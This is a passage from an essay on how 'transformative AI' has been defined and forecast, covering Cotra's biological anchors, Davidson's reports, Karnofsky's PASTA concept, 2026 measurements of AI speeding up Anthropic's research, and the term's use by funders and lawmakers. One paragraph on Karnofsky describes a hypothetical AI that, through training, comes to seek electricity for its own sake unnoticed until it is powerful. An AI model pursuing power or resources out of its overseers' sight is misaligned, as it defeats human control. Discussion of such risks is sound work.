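Cotra then had to decide how much computing power the virtual human would need. Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much it would take to match the brain. As Cotra explained it, his central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming that each connection between neurons fires about once a second and each firing takes one to ten operations. Complicated processes inside the neurons might add to this, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than connections, so each neuron would need an extremely large amount of computation to change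 the total much. Many people find this too simple for something as mysterious as the brain, and Cotra accepted that readers would disagree widely about it.

Cotra estimated that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times the figure for the brain, after making two adjustments. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But the things people design are often worse than their natural counterparts. A camera has fewer pixels than an eye, takes up more room and costs more to make, and a solar panel captures sunlight more efficiently than a leaf but costs far more to make. Cotra guessed that AI designs in 2020 were worse than the brain by a factor of about a hundred.

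### The year someone could afford to train it

Her last substitution was to date transformative AI by the year when someone could afford the computation to train such a model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which lets forecasters work with a quantity they can measure and price.

Earlier forecasters, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, usually predicted AGI between 2010 and 2030, based on the price of computers as powerful as the human brain. Cotra thought this was too early because someone with such a computer would still have to find a program that makes it intelligent. Training is the search for that program, and it can take vastly more computation than running the program afterward.

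Her model starts from the formula F × H × K × P^α for the number of operations needed to train the AI. F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of its own experience (10¹⁶), P is its number of adjustable parameters (about 3 × 10¹⁴), K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience it has to learn from, and H is the length of each piece in seconds. Depending on H, the median requirement is between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations. Cotra ran this calculation with short, medium and long values of H, and added three other "anchors" based on the size of the human genome, the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the computation performed over the whole of evolution. She weighted all six to get one probability distribution for the number of operations training would require in 2020, which covered about 22 orders of magnitude. Then she projected how quickly better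 algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would become cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend, and calculated the chance that someone could afford the training by each year. In 2020 her median estimate was about 2052, which she has since abandoned.

The vagueness of the original definition carries over to H, which Cotra called the "effective horizon length", roughly how long a model must work before it gets useful feedback on whether it did well. A customer service program can learn from exchanges lasting a few minutes, and perhaps from single words, because a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Cotra thought models trained this way could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the valuable work people did. But an economy that doubled every three years might need AI that could run a business or pursue a line of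 research, where the results of a decision can take years to appear.

Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, and this was her largest source of uncertainty. All else equal, going from one second to one year multiplies the compute needed for training by about 30 million. So uncertainty about what AI must do to be transformative can make estimates of training compute vary by many more orders of magnitude than a dispute about the brain would.

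Cotra also said that developers who could pay for the computation might still lack the data or training environments needed to build a transformative model. She gave an 80% chance that 2020 techniques would produce one if people scaled them up with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. She did not account for wars or other events that could halt research. All of these factors could make the true date later. She thought the resulting error was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty already in her forecasting model.

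Some professional forecasters seem to have thought the gap was larger. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest to predict dangers to humanity, estimated several of the quantities in Cotra's model. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting those estimates into her model produced earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants gave when asked for their overall view. They may have doubted that affordable training would quickly lead to transformative AI, or they may have been inconsistent.

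Unlike Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, this last step has inputs that other people can check, which is a great advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked them several years later and found that Cotra had been close on both the price of computing and the willingness to spend, more or less predicting the boom in data centres. Her serious error was on algorithms, whose efficiency improved by about 200% a year where she had expected about 30%. Compounded over six years, that is a factor of 729 instead of about 5, a gap of about 150 times. She had warned in the report that she had done very little research on this input.

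### Davidson's separate questions about capability and growth

In 2021 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, wrote one report on when AGI might arrive and another on whether advanced AI could greatly accelerate economic growth. He did not forecast the impact milestone directly.

Davidson's report, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, used much the same definition of AGI as Open Philanthropy's glossary, based on cognitive tasks, but required that the programs cost no more than a human. Davidson wanted to know when someone should expect AGI if they knew when AI research began and how much effort people had put into it, but had no detailed knowledge of its progress. He treated each year of research as an attempt that might succeed. This method needs a definite success, such as the first program able to do the specified tasks, so it would fit a slow change in civilisation badly.

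The simplest version of his method shows how it works. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in m. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1 in (m + n), because each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. With m = 300 and 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 365. The chance of success at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is

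1 − 364/380 = 16/380,

or about 4%. Davidson also considered versions in which attempts became more frequent as the field acquired more researchers and more computing power, and his central estimate was about 8%.

The result depends heavily on the starting value of m. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic version of this calculation, sets m at 2, which implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. The rule would give a probability of nearly 20% for the period from 2021 to 2036. Davidson chose values that give lower odds, based on how often ambitious research projects and major technological developments had succeeded in the past. His result is therefore a starting point more than a prediction about AI, and a forecaster should revise it based on what AI systems can do.

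In his other report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson examined whether AI could produce the growth in Cotra's definition. He explained that Open Philanthropy wanted a working timeline for transformative AI to help it choose between causes, and that Cotra used the term for AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year. If such growth were impossible, no AI could meet her definition, however capable it was.

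He found that standard economic models, designed to explain growth since 1900, often predict explosive growth if AI can replace human workers. In most of these models, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to operate them. If the machines can also do the people's work, that limit disappears. Suppose $100,000 of machines, including AI workers, produces $60,000 of output a year. If the owners spend half of that on new machines and $10,000 of the old ones wear out, the stock grows by $20,000, or 20%, and output grows with it year after year. Growth would be faster still if the machines also did research that made each new generation more productive.

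*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later review of the economic literature, supports the general point. It concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if machines did no research. But these are results about economic models, and in a companion blog post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson said only that his arguments made explosive growth plausible.

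He also set a demanding condition for it, that AI replace human workers in most jobs, including cutting-edge science, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories. The AGI in his other report only had to do cognitive tasks. It could design a better factory without being able to build one, so explosive growth might not come until robots could do the physical work.

Together, the two reports divide the original question into parts that people can examine separately. The chance that AGI brings about explosive growth by a given year is

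P(AGI early enough) × P(explosive growth in time, given that AGI).

Suppose there is an 8% chance of AGI by a given date and a 50% chance that AGI would transform the economy. Multiplying them gives 4%, to which a forecaster must add the chance that AI short of AGI transforms the economy. Separating the two probabilities lets economists dispute the 50% without knowing much about AI, and AI researchers dispute the 8% without a theory of growth. Cotra's report also contains both judgements, but the one about growth is implicit in her assumption about how capable a transformative model must be.

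Even within Open Philanthropy, people described Cotra's results differently. Davidson's growth report presents her forecast as one about growth of 20–30% a year, while his blog post gives it as an 80% chance of "human-level AI" by 2100. Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, told readers they could roughly read her main chart as the probability that transformative AI would exist by each year, though the report was more nuanced. Strictly, she had estimated when a developer could afford a particular amount of computation. These events might happen close together, but anyone who doubts a link between them should not give them all the same date.

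### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2030 at 15%.

She had also changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially in scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, if that made AI progress many times faster. The resulting AI would soon be able to build the more general systems she had originally imagined.

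She illustrated this with a calculation. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, an AI developer that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. The AI scientist would then arrive shortly after the AI developer, and the world would start to change almost as soon as the AI developer arrived.

This reduced the computation needed for training in two ways. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. A model could also learn from shorter pieces of experience, because programming gives quick feedback. Cotra added that code shows much of the reasoning behind a program, whereas a published biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. She no longer thought the model would need to pick up completely new skills as efficiently as people do.

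Some of her readers doubted the tenfold acceleration. One argued that AI research was often limited by the computing power available for large experiments, and that an automated researcher would still have to wait for the results. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, making the other half ten times as fast reduces the total to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original, so the project goes less than twice as fast. The AI developer might then arrive many years before the AI scientist, which would make it a poor substitute as a milestone. Another reader accepted that AI could improve AI, but thought that automating science in general would take something more.

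The medians of 2050 and 2040 therefore refer to different events. Cotra put the lower bar first in a list of reasons arranged roughly by importance, but she did not say how many of the ten years came from it. Another reason was that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had expected that amount to double every two and a half years, so the correction equaled about eight years of hardware progress. It shortened the forecast by less than that, because better algorithms and larger budgets were also reducing the wait. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and AI had advanced faster on several tests than forecasters had predicted.

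One piece of evidence pointed the other way. Cotra was somewhat surprised not to have seen more companies making money from language-model products, such as assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping. She took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or that turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had believed. The second possibility is a problem for any forecaster who predicts when AI will have an effect by predicting when it will gain a capability.

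The ten-year change had little effect on funding. It was in theory a reason to move money from other causes to AI, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it did, and was limited by its capacity to find and evaluate grants. Cotra expected the main change in her own behaviour to be expressing more urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety. She was also wary of her own judgement, because most of her social circle believed in short timelines and she had been criticised far more for being too slow than for being too fast.

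### Milestones in use in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses a milestone close to Cotra's revised one. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition uses this hypothetical choice to describe a capability, so the milestone can be met without the company firing anyone or the rest of the economy changing.

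The project's original method also resembles Cotra's. It began with METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of coding task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters used this to estimate how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would require. In a mid-2026 update they reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Time horizon has advantages over the brain as a proxy, because researchers can test new AI systems every few months and see whether they are on the expected path. But the measurements can become less reliable as AI systems improve. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, cautioned that its measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

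The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, used a much stricter capability threshold in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

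The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if the milestone is reached this century. Their median probability of that was 80%, so combining the two medians gives a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050. A median without that condition would be later.

An Automated Coder could exist for many years before AI surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and editors, so the two forecasts can both be right even if their dates are far apart. Neither forecast requires any change in economic growth. The institute decides when a vaguely defined event has happened by asking its panel to vote. Cotra's tenfold acceleration would need no vote, but by her definition it could go unobserved indefinitely if people chose not to use the AI that made it possible.

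## The narrower target in the "most important century" essays

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote a series of blog essays to persuade general readers that AI might make this century unlike any other. Cotra's milestone, a tenfold rise in economic growth, suited a technical report but gives newcomers little idea of what the AI would do, so Karnofsky instead described AI that does the work of scientists and engineers.

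### The argument of the essays

Karnofsky's main claim in *The Most Important Century*, a series collected on Cold Takes, is that the twenty-first century could matter more to humanity than any other, past or future. He thought people might create technology after which "humans as we know them" are no longer the main force in world events. Whatever replaced them might then build civilisations stable enough to occupy the whole galaxy for billions of years. He was very unsure whether this would be good or bad, but he thought people alive today could affect how it went.

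Karnofsky began with space expansion rather than AI. He argued that people or their descendants will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually, and that no other form of life seems to have done so yet. Anyone alive now is therefore near the very beginning of that expansion, even if it starts 100,000 years from now. He then argued that recent economic growth is unusual and can't last. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size after 10,000 years, and the galaxy has far fewer atoms than that. He concluded that people should expect growth to stagnate, collapse or speed up a great deal, rather than continue at its current rate.

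In the series, Karnofsky presents AI as the most likely cause of a speed-up. He knew how hard this was to believe, because such claims had seemed too "wild" to him for many years. He also had to summarise hundreds of pages of technical reports for people who would never read them.

### A looser definition and a concrete example

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He cited the Industrial Revolution as the most recent event of this kind, and the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans as earlier ones. In a footnote, he referred readers to Cotra's report for a fuller definition.

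In the 2016 definition, the agricultural and industrial revolutions set a minimum size for the change. In the essays they are only examples, and readers must decide how different a "qualitatively different" future has to be. The AI also only has to be "powerful enough" to bring about that future, whereas in 2016 it had to set off an actual transition.

Karnofsky's concrete example was PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which means AI that can "essentially automate" all the human work needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement.

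PASTA is close to Definition #2, which covers AI able to do everything scientists would have to do to develop some world-changing technology. Both require the AI to replace people instead of merely helping them, but PASTA has to work across science and technology in general. An AI that could develop fusion reactors unaided but was useless at everything else would not be PASTA, though it might have qualified under the 2016 definition if fusion went on to change the world.

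PASTA also covers more kinds of work within each project. Karnofsky's examples include writing papers, criticising blueprints and designing manufacturing processes, many of which are jobs for engineers. This resolves one doubt about the 2016 wording, which was whether mixing reagents counted as part of a scientist's job. If people still have to mix them, some human activity remains, so AI that only designs the experiments is not PASTA. The word "essentially" allows a few exceptions, though Karnofsky didn't say how many.

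The other difference is that PASTA need not have any effect. Under Definition #2, what the AI invents must go on to drive a transition, whereas PASTA exists as soon as AI can do the work. The consequence was no longer part of Karnofsky's definition of the milestone, but he used it to argue that the milestone mattered.

Karnofsky also hoped that talking about PASTA would shed some "baggage" from the debate over AGI, because he thought something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century. PASTA would not have to write novels or look after children, but it would still need a very wide range of abilities, including planning, learning from textbooks and thinking of new ideas. He assumed that any AGI would also be PASTA, which is doubtful if AGI means only cognitive ability, as it did for his colleague Davidson.

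### Why PASTA might be many systems

Karnofsky used the term PASTA for either a single system or a collection of systems. To show how machine learning might produce it, he first imagined a simple method that he considered wildly impractical. A developer would train an AI to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of people would score how much each move helped. The AI would improve by trial and error, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

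He thought it more likely that developers would train different AIs for different jobs. One might write papers. Others might judge whether a paper was original or contained errors, and developers could use those judgements to train a better writer. "Manager" AIs could divide the work among the rest. Each system might be profitable in its own way, without anyone planning to automate all of science. Eventually, a set of these systems would be able to do everything in research that had once required a person.

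This restores a possibility that Cotra left out when she based her forecast on a single trained model. It also makes it easy to miss when PASTA arrives. Suppose existing AIs can do everything in science except handle laboratory animals, and a small company then starts selling a robot that does this well. PASTA arrives with the robot, although newspapers may treat the robot as a minor product.

### From automated research to a transformed world

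PASTA matters only if automating research would transform the world. Karnofsky's argument that it would do so mixes claims about AI's future capabilities with claims about the effects those capabilities would have.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| New ideas let people produce more from the same resources. | Consequence |
| Innovation depends on human minds, and the human population grows slowly. | Partly capability, since it assumes that existing AI can't do all the work |
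| AI will be able to do all the human work in research. | Capability (this is PASTA) |
| PASTA will be able to copy itself and find better, cheaper ways to make more PASTA. | Capability |
| More AI researchers will have more ideas, which will lead to still more AI researchers, so science will advance explosively. | Consequence |
| The resulting technologies will bring about a qualitatively different future. | Consequence |

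Invented figures can illustrate how much the feedback loop could matter. If the world has 10 million researchers and their number grows by 1% a year, it has about 11 million after ten years. Suppose instead that it has 10 million AI researchers, whose discoveries halve the cost of running each one every year. The same budget then pays for 20 million after one year and about 10 billion after ten. If a larger workforce also made discoveries faster, the number would grow even more quickly.

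Computers already helped with research in 2021, so Karnofsky had to explain why this loop wasn't running yet. He answered that people still had to do part of the work, and there were only so many people. As long as some tasks need people, those tasks limit how fast the whole project can go. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the project goes ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast.

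The same arithmetic is a problem for Karnofsky, because research that went ten times as fast might transform the world well before PASTA existed. In an appendix to the series, he listed full automation as a "weak point" and admitted that he could have done more to explain how complete the automation had to be.

Karnofsky's argument does not imply that the new future would be good. He thought developers might understand very little about how PASTA worked inside, since training rewards results without specifying how the AI should get them. He imagined a system that gains control of more electricity whenever it succeeds, because successful inventions tend to make money. It might come to seek electricity for its own sake, and nobody might notice until it was powerful. The outcomes he took seriously included a world of "digital people", computer simulations of human beings that can be copied and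 run at high speed, and technology that could wipe out humanity.

### The year Karnofsky most wanted to know

Karnofsky wrote that if he could have a good estimate of just one number, it would probably be the year in which someone develops transformative AI, though he allowed that the answer might be "never". He reasoned that the sooner PASTA might arrive, the sooner the world could change radically, and the more important it was to start thinking about how to make that change go well.

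His own estimates on Cold Takes were for something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative AI. The table compares them with two other sets of estimates he discussed. Davidson's figures come from his report on when AGI might arrive. The remaining column comes from Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey, in which 352 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

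| By the end of | Karnofsky in 2021 | Davidson's best guess for AGI | Surveyed researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | More than 10% | 8% | About 20% |
| 2060 | About 50% | About 13% | About 50% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | 20% | About 70% |

Karnofsky's estimates are close to the survey's, but he didn't put much weight on the agreement. Some of the researchers had answered a separate question about when machines could automate AI research, and their median answer was about 2104. The median date for machines that could do every task was about 2061. The two dates can't both be right, because AI research is one of the tasks. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the respondents hadn't thought very hard about the questions, and he relied mainly on Cotra's forecast.

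He estimated the effects separately. If transformative AI arrived this century, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the minimum figures, starting with 2/3 for transformative AI this century, gives about 33% for humans losing their central role and about 17% for both developments. Because the estimates are separate, a reader can accept his forecast of the technology and change only the probabilities for its effects.

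Karnofsky also considered the objection that the world doesn't change this fast. The world economy had grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while PASTA might mean growth of 100% a year or more. If AI were about to cause such growth, growth should already have been speeding up, but in the richest countries it was stagnating. He thought this a reasonable argument, especially against forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. His main reply was that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history. One projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he offered it only as a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

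### Whether anyone could check the forecast

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that both "transformative AI" and "PASTA" were too vague to forecast. He was applying the standard of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and asks for predictions that people can later judge right or wrong. He thought almost any large change could count as "a new, qualitatively different future", and that even under the fuller definition, one could argue that the software of the past eighty years already qualified.

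The commenter objected that Karnofsky never specified how much PASTA had to speed up science. Computers already do most of the calculations, illustrations and simulations that scientists once did by hand, and a scientist from an earlier century might say that machines had taken over most of the work. He thought PASTA could arrive in the same way, with automation rising from 90% to 99% of the work over many years while the economy grew at its usual rate.

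Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was "quite vague" and was not a term he could give to superforecasters. He kept it because it referred to something important and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He had mostly used the simple definition in the essays because he thought PASTA and digital people made his meaning easy to see. On PASTA, he believed that enough automation would make science advance faster than ever before, but he accepted that this was not self-evident and that the series had not tightly proven it.

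The commenter was not satisfied and asked why Karnofsky had built four essays around forecasting the year if the term didn't allow predictions that anyone could check. He thought Karnofsky should at least have warned readers of this when giving his probabilities.

I'd grant him most of this, one might say of the looser definition, but PASTA is less exposed to it.

A judge could at least visit laboratories and ask which tasks still needed a person. But forecasters could disagree about what "essentially" means. If AI did 95% of the work of science in 2040 and 99.9% in 2055, one forecaster could say that PASTA had arrived in 2040 and another could say 2055.

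A more precise milestone can be less useful. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked when a single AI system will pass a two-hour conversation test with human judges trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, and score well on sets of academic and programming questions. Anyone could check whether a system had met these criteria, but another reader of Karnofsky's essays pointed out that groups of AIs might begin to transform the economy before any one of them could build the model car. This reader thought Karnofsky had chosen the right capability because Karnofsky started from the outcome that mattered, explosive growth, and worked back to its constraint, the limited number of human minds.

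This is a good reason to watch AI's progress in research more closely than its progress in assembling models. It doesn't resolve the complaint about vagueness, because a forecaster can watch the right thing and still be unable to tell when it has happened.

### AI research in 2026

By 2026 there was some direct evidence, most of it from AI research and development, where AI could improve AI. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its own work in this field its model Claude was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

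Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, the only level that resembles PASTA, because a person still directs or supervises the work at every lower level. The 26% therefore does not mean that Anthropic was a quarter of the way to PASTA, though the rise suggests that Claude could handle much longer stretches of research than it could six months earlier. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

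Karnofsky's argument also requires research to speed up, which a measure of who does the work can't establish. Anthropic has a threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Its later estimates were higher. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites at least 1.5 times the old pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document published with the model, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

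METR, an outside research group, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. Subtracting that share implies that the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

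METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far for the feedback loop in Karnofsky's argument, and the loop seems to have begun while people were still doing much of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that researchers used AI mostly as an assistant. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A funder who used PASTA as a warning sign, and so waited for AI to do all the human work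 in research, would miss the acceleration that came first, as a funder who waited for HLMI might have.

In Karnofsky's loop, the pace keeps rising because each generation of AI helps to build a better one. A doubling alone doesn't show that such an explosion has begun, since a very useful tool could double a company's pace without raising it further. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, which fits the loop better, but a year of data isn't enough to be sure. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would be less than a year away if the acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

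The measurements have other weaknesses. Infobae notes that the index of test scores behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and one person's gain does not necessarily speed up the whole company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not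 yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

Public tests cover smaller parts of research. In one of them, CORE-Bench, an AI must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Scientists must be able to reproduce results, but in this test somebody else has already chosen the question, collected the data and written the program.

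AI has also contributed to other fields, including mathematics, where it helped settle a problem after 87 years, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Mathematics and AI research both suit existing systems well because a program can do most of the work on a computer. PASTA would also have to grow cells, repair instruments, build trial factories and test drugs on patients. Anthropic's index measures none of this work, and much of it would take just as long with faster thinking. AI might design a drug trial in an afternoon, for example, but the trial could still need to follow patients for five years.

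## When a milestone defined by consequences suits a decision, and when it does not

The vagueness of "transformative AI" matters more for some uses than others. Karnofsky could use his own judgement of what counted, but two people who bet on the date need someone to settle the bet. Muehlhauser had already shown in 2015 that people worried about jobs should watch for different things than people worried about losing control of AI. The table compares four groups who plan around advanced AI, using the same questions for each.

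| Who | What must they decide? | When must they act? | Who must agree that the milestone has been reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders choosing causes | How much money and staff time to give to AI | Years ahead, while a field can still grow | Nobody outside the organisation |
| Lawmakers | What to forbid | Before the harm | Regulators, courts and the companies they regulate, and other governments if there is a treaty |
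| AI companies | Whether to train or release a model, and with what safeguards | Before each release, and sometimes during training | The company's staff, and any outside evaluators it admits |
| People trying to prevent a catastrophe | Which work to start and which to abandon | While they can still affect the outcome | Only the people they work with |

### Funders choosing causes

Coefficient Giving still uses the term, most visibly in the name of its Navigating Transformative AI fund. Rosenfeld (2026), the deputy director responsible for that fund and for biosecurity, wrote *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* to explain to his friends and family what he and his colleagues think about. His scenarios include AI that can do practically everything people can, only faster and better, and decades of scientific progress in months or years. He asked his readers to think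 of everything that has changed since 1500 and imagine that much change within five years.

That is at least as large as the change in Karnofsky's one-sentence definition, since the industrial revolution is part of what has happened since 1500. It is also much faster, though Karnofsky set no speed. But Rosenfeld offered the comparison as an illustration and gave no minimum for AI to reach. Even without a precise threshold, readers can agree with his statement that as of March 2026 AI had not transformed the world or automated many jobs. He also wrote that he did not yet find it very useful in his own work.

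Rosenfeld paid more attention to trends. Besides METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, he cited Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $9 billion at the end of 2025. The five biggest technology companies were on course to spend over $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme. He thought revenue was in some ways a more trustworthy sign of real-world impact than test scores, though he allowed that the investment might be a bubble. Revenue is a consequence of AI that anyone can follow from year to year, but $9 billion falls far short of an industrial revolution, and many products have sold quickly without changing civilisation.

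The term serves a clearer purpose in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for work on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI", with a budget of $10–30 million. Staff wanted proposals that prepare for a drastically changed world. In one of their scenarios, AI compresses many decades of biomedical progress into a few years, and the main difficulty becomes approving treatments and getting them to poor people, rather than discovering them. In another, AI takes over call centres and outsourced programming, and poor countries lose one of the ways other countries became richer.

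The staff left catastrophic risks to the Navigating Transformative AI fund and excluded projects that merely use AI as a tool in health, education or farming. A group helping African regulators prepare for many new drugs could therefore apply, but a group with an AI app for diagnosing malaria could not. The size of the change still affects which projects get money, as it did in 2016. However, the loss of outsourcing jobs could be a disaster for several countries and still be a far smaller change than the industrial revolution, so the threshold seems to be lower, or at least looser. Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for futures it had not thought of, which a strict threshold would make difficult.

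Other documents use the term as little more than a label. A recruitment post by the funder's staff, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, refers to "AI safety / navigating transformative AI" as a single area of work. In the organisation's call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026 and survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the staff forecast that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about fifteen years. Karnofsky, by contrast, had forecast the transition first and treated the harm as a separate question.

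EA Funds, which pools money from donors in the effective altruism movement, adopted the term in August 2026, when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund under new management. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing manager explained that the fund had a new name because the old fund's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people and the new team should be judged on its own record. A footnote adds that the old fund's remit was "broadly longtermist", though it had come to focus mostly on AI risk, while the new fund is specifically about powerful AI. These are good reasons to change the name, but neither explains why EA Funds chose "transformative" over "advanced" or "powerful".

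On its *Transformative AI Fund* page, EA Funds warns donors who doubt that AI will be "particularly transformative", or that it poses significant risks, that they should probably give elsewhere. The page doesn't define "particularly", so each donor has to decide what it means. This does little harm, because a donor who imagines a second internet and one who imagines a second industrial revolution can each decide whether to give $1,000 without agreeing on a definition.

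For both organisations, the term now mostly names a field. I think this follows naturally from the success of the 2016 decision, since staff who already work on AI full time no longer need a milestone to decide whether to start. In 2016, though, Karnofsky could say what would have lowered his estimate, and a lower estimate would have meant less staff time. A fund with "transformative AI" in its name has no such test, so its managers could go on making grants for years after the evidence stopped justifying them. They can avoid this by keeping a separate numerical forecast and deciding beforehand how low it would have to fall before they moved money to something else.

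### Lawmakers

Legislators have much less freedom, because other people have to obey their definition and some will pay lawyers to find a way round it. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Katalina Hernandez (2025) criticised proposed bans that describe AGI as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a ban has to apply before the harm, and that if the law identifies the forbidden thing only by its final outcome, nobody can enforce it until that outcome has happened, which in the case of extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

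This objection is too hasty, because the proposals she described refer to AI that *could* lead to extinction, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the event. The prosecutor would have to prove the "could", and researchers face the same difficulty when they define transformative AI by its potential. One expert witness would testify that the system might kill everyone, another would testify that this was science fiction, and the judge would have no accepted way to choose between them. The objection to outcome definitions still holds in this form, but it is more about evidence than timing.

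Hernandez wanted the law to forbid earlier conditions that make the outcome possible, and she gave three examples from existing law. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data. Under American export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. European manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took every possible care. The last example is weaker, because product liability removes the need to prove fault but normally still requires that somebody has suffered an injury or loss.

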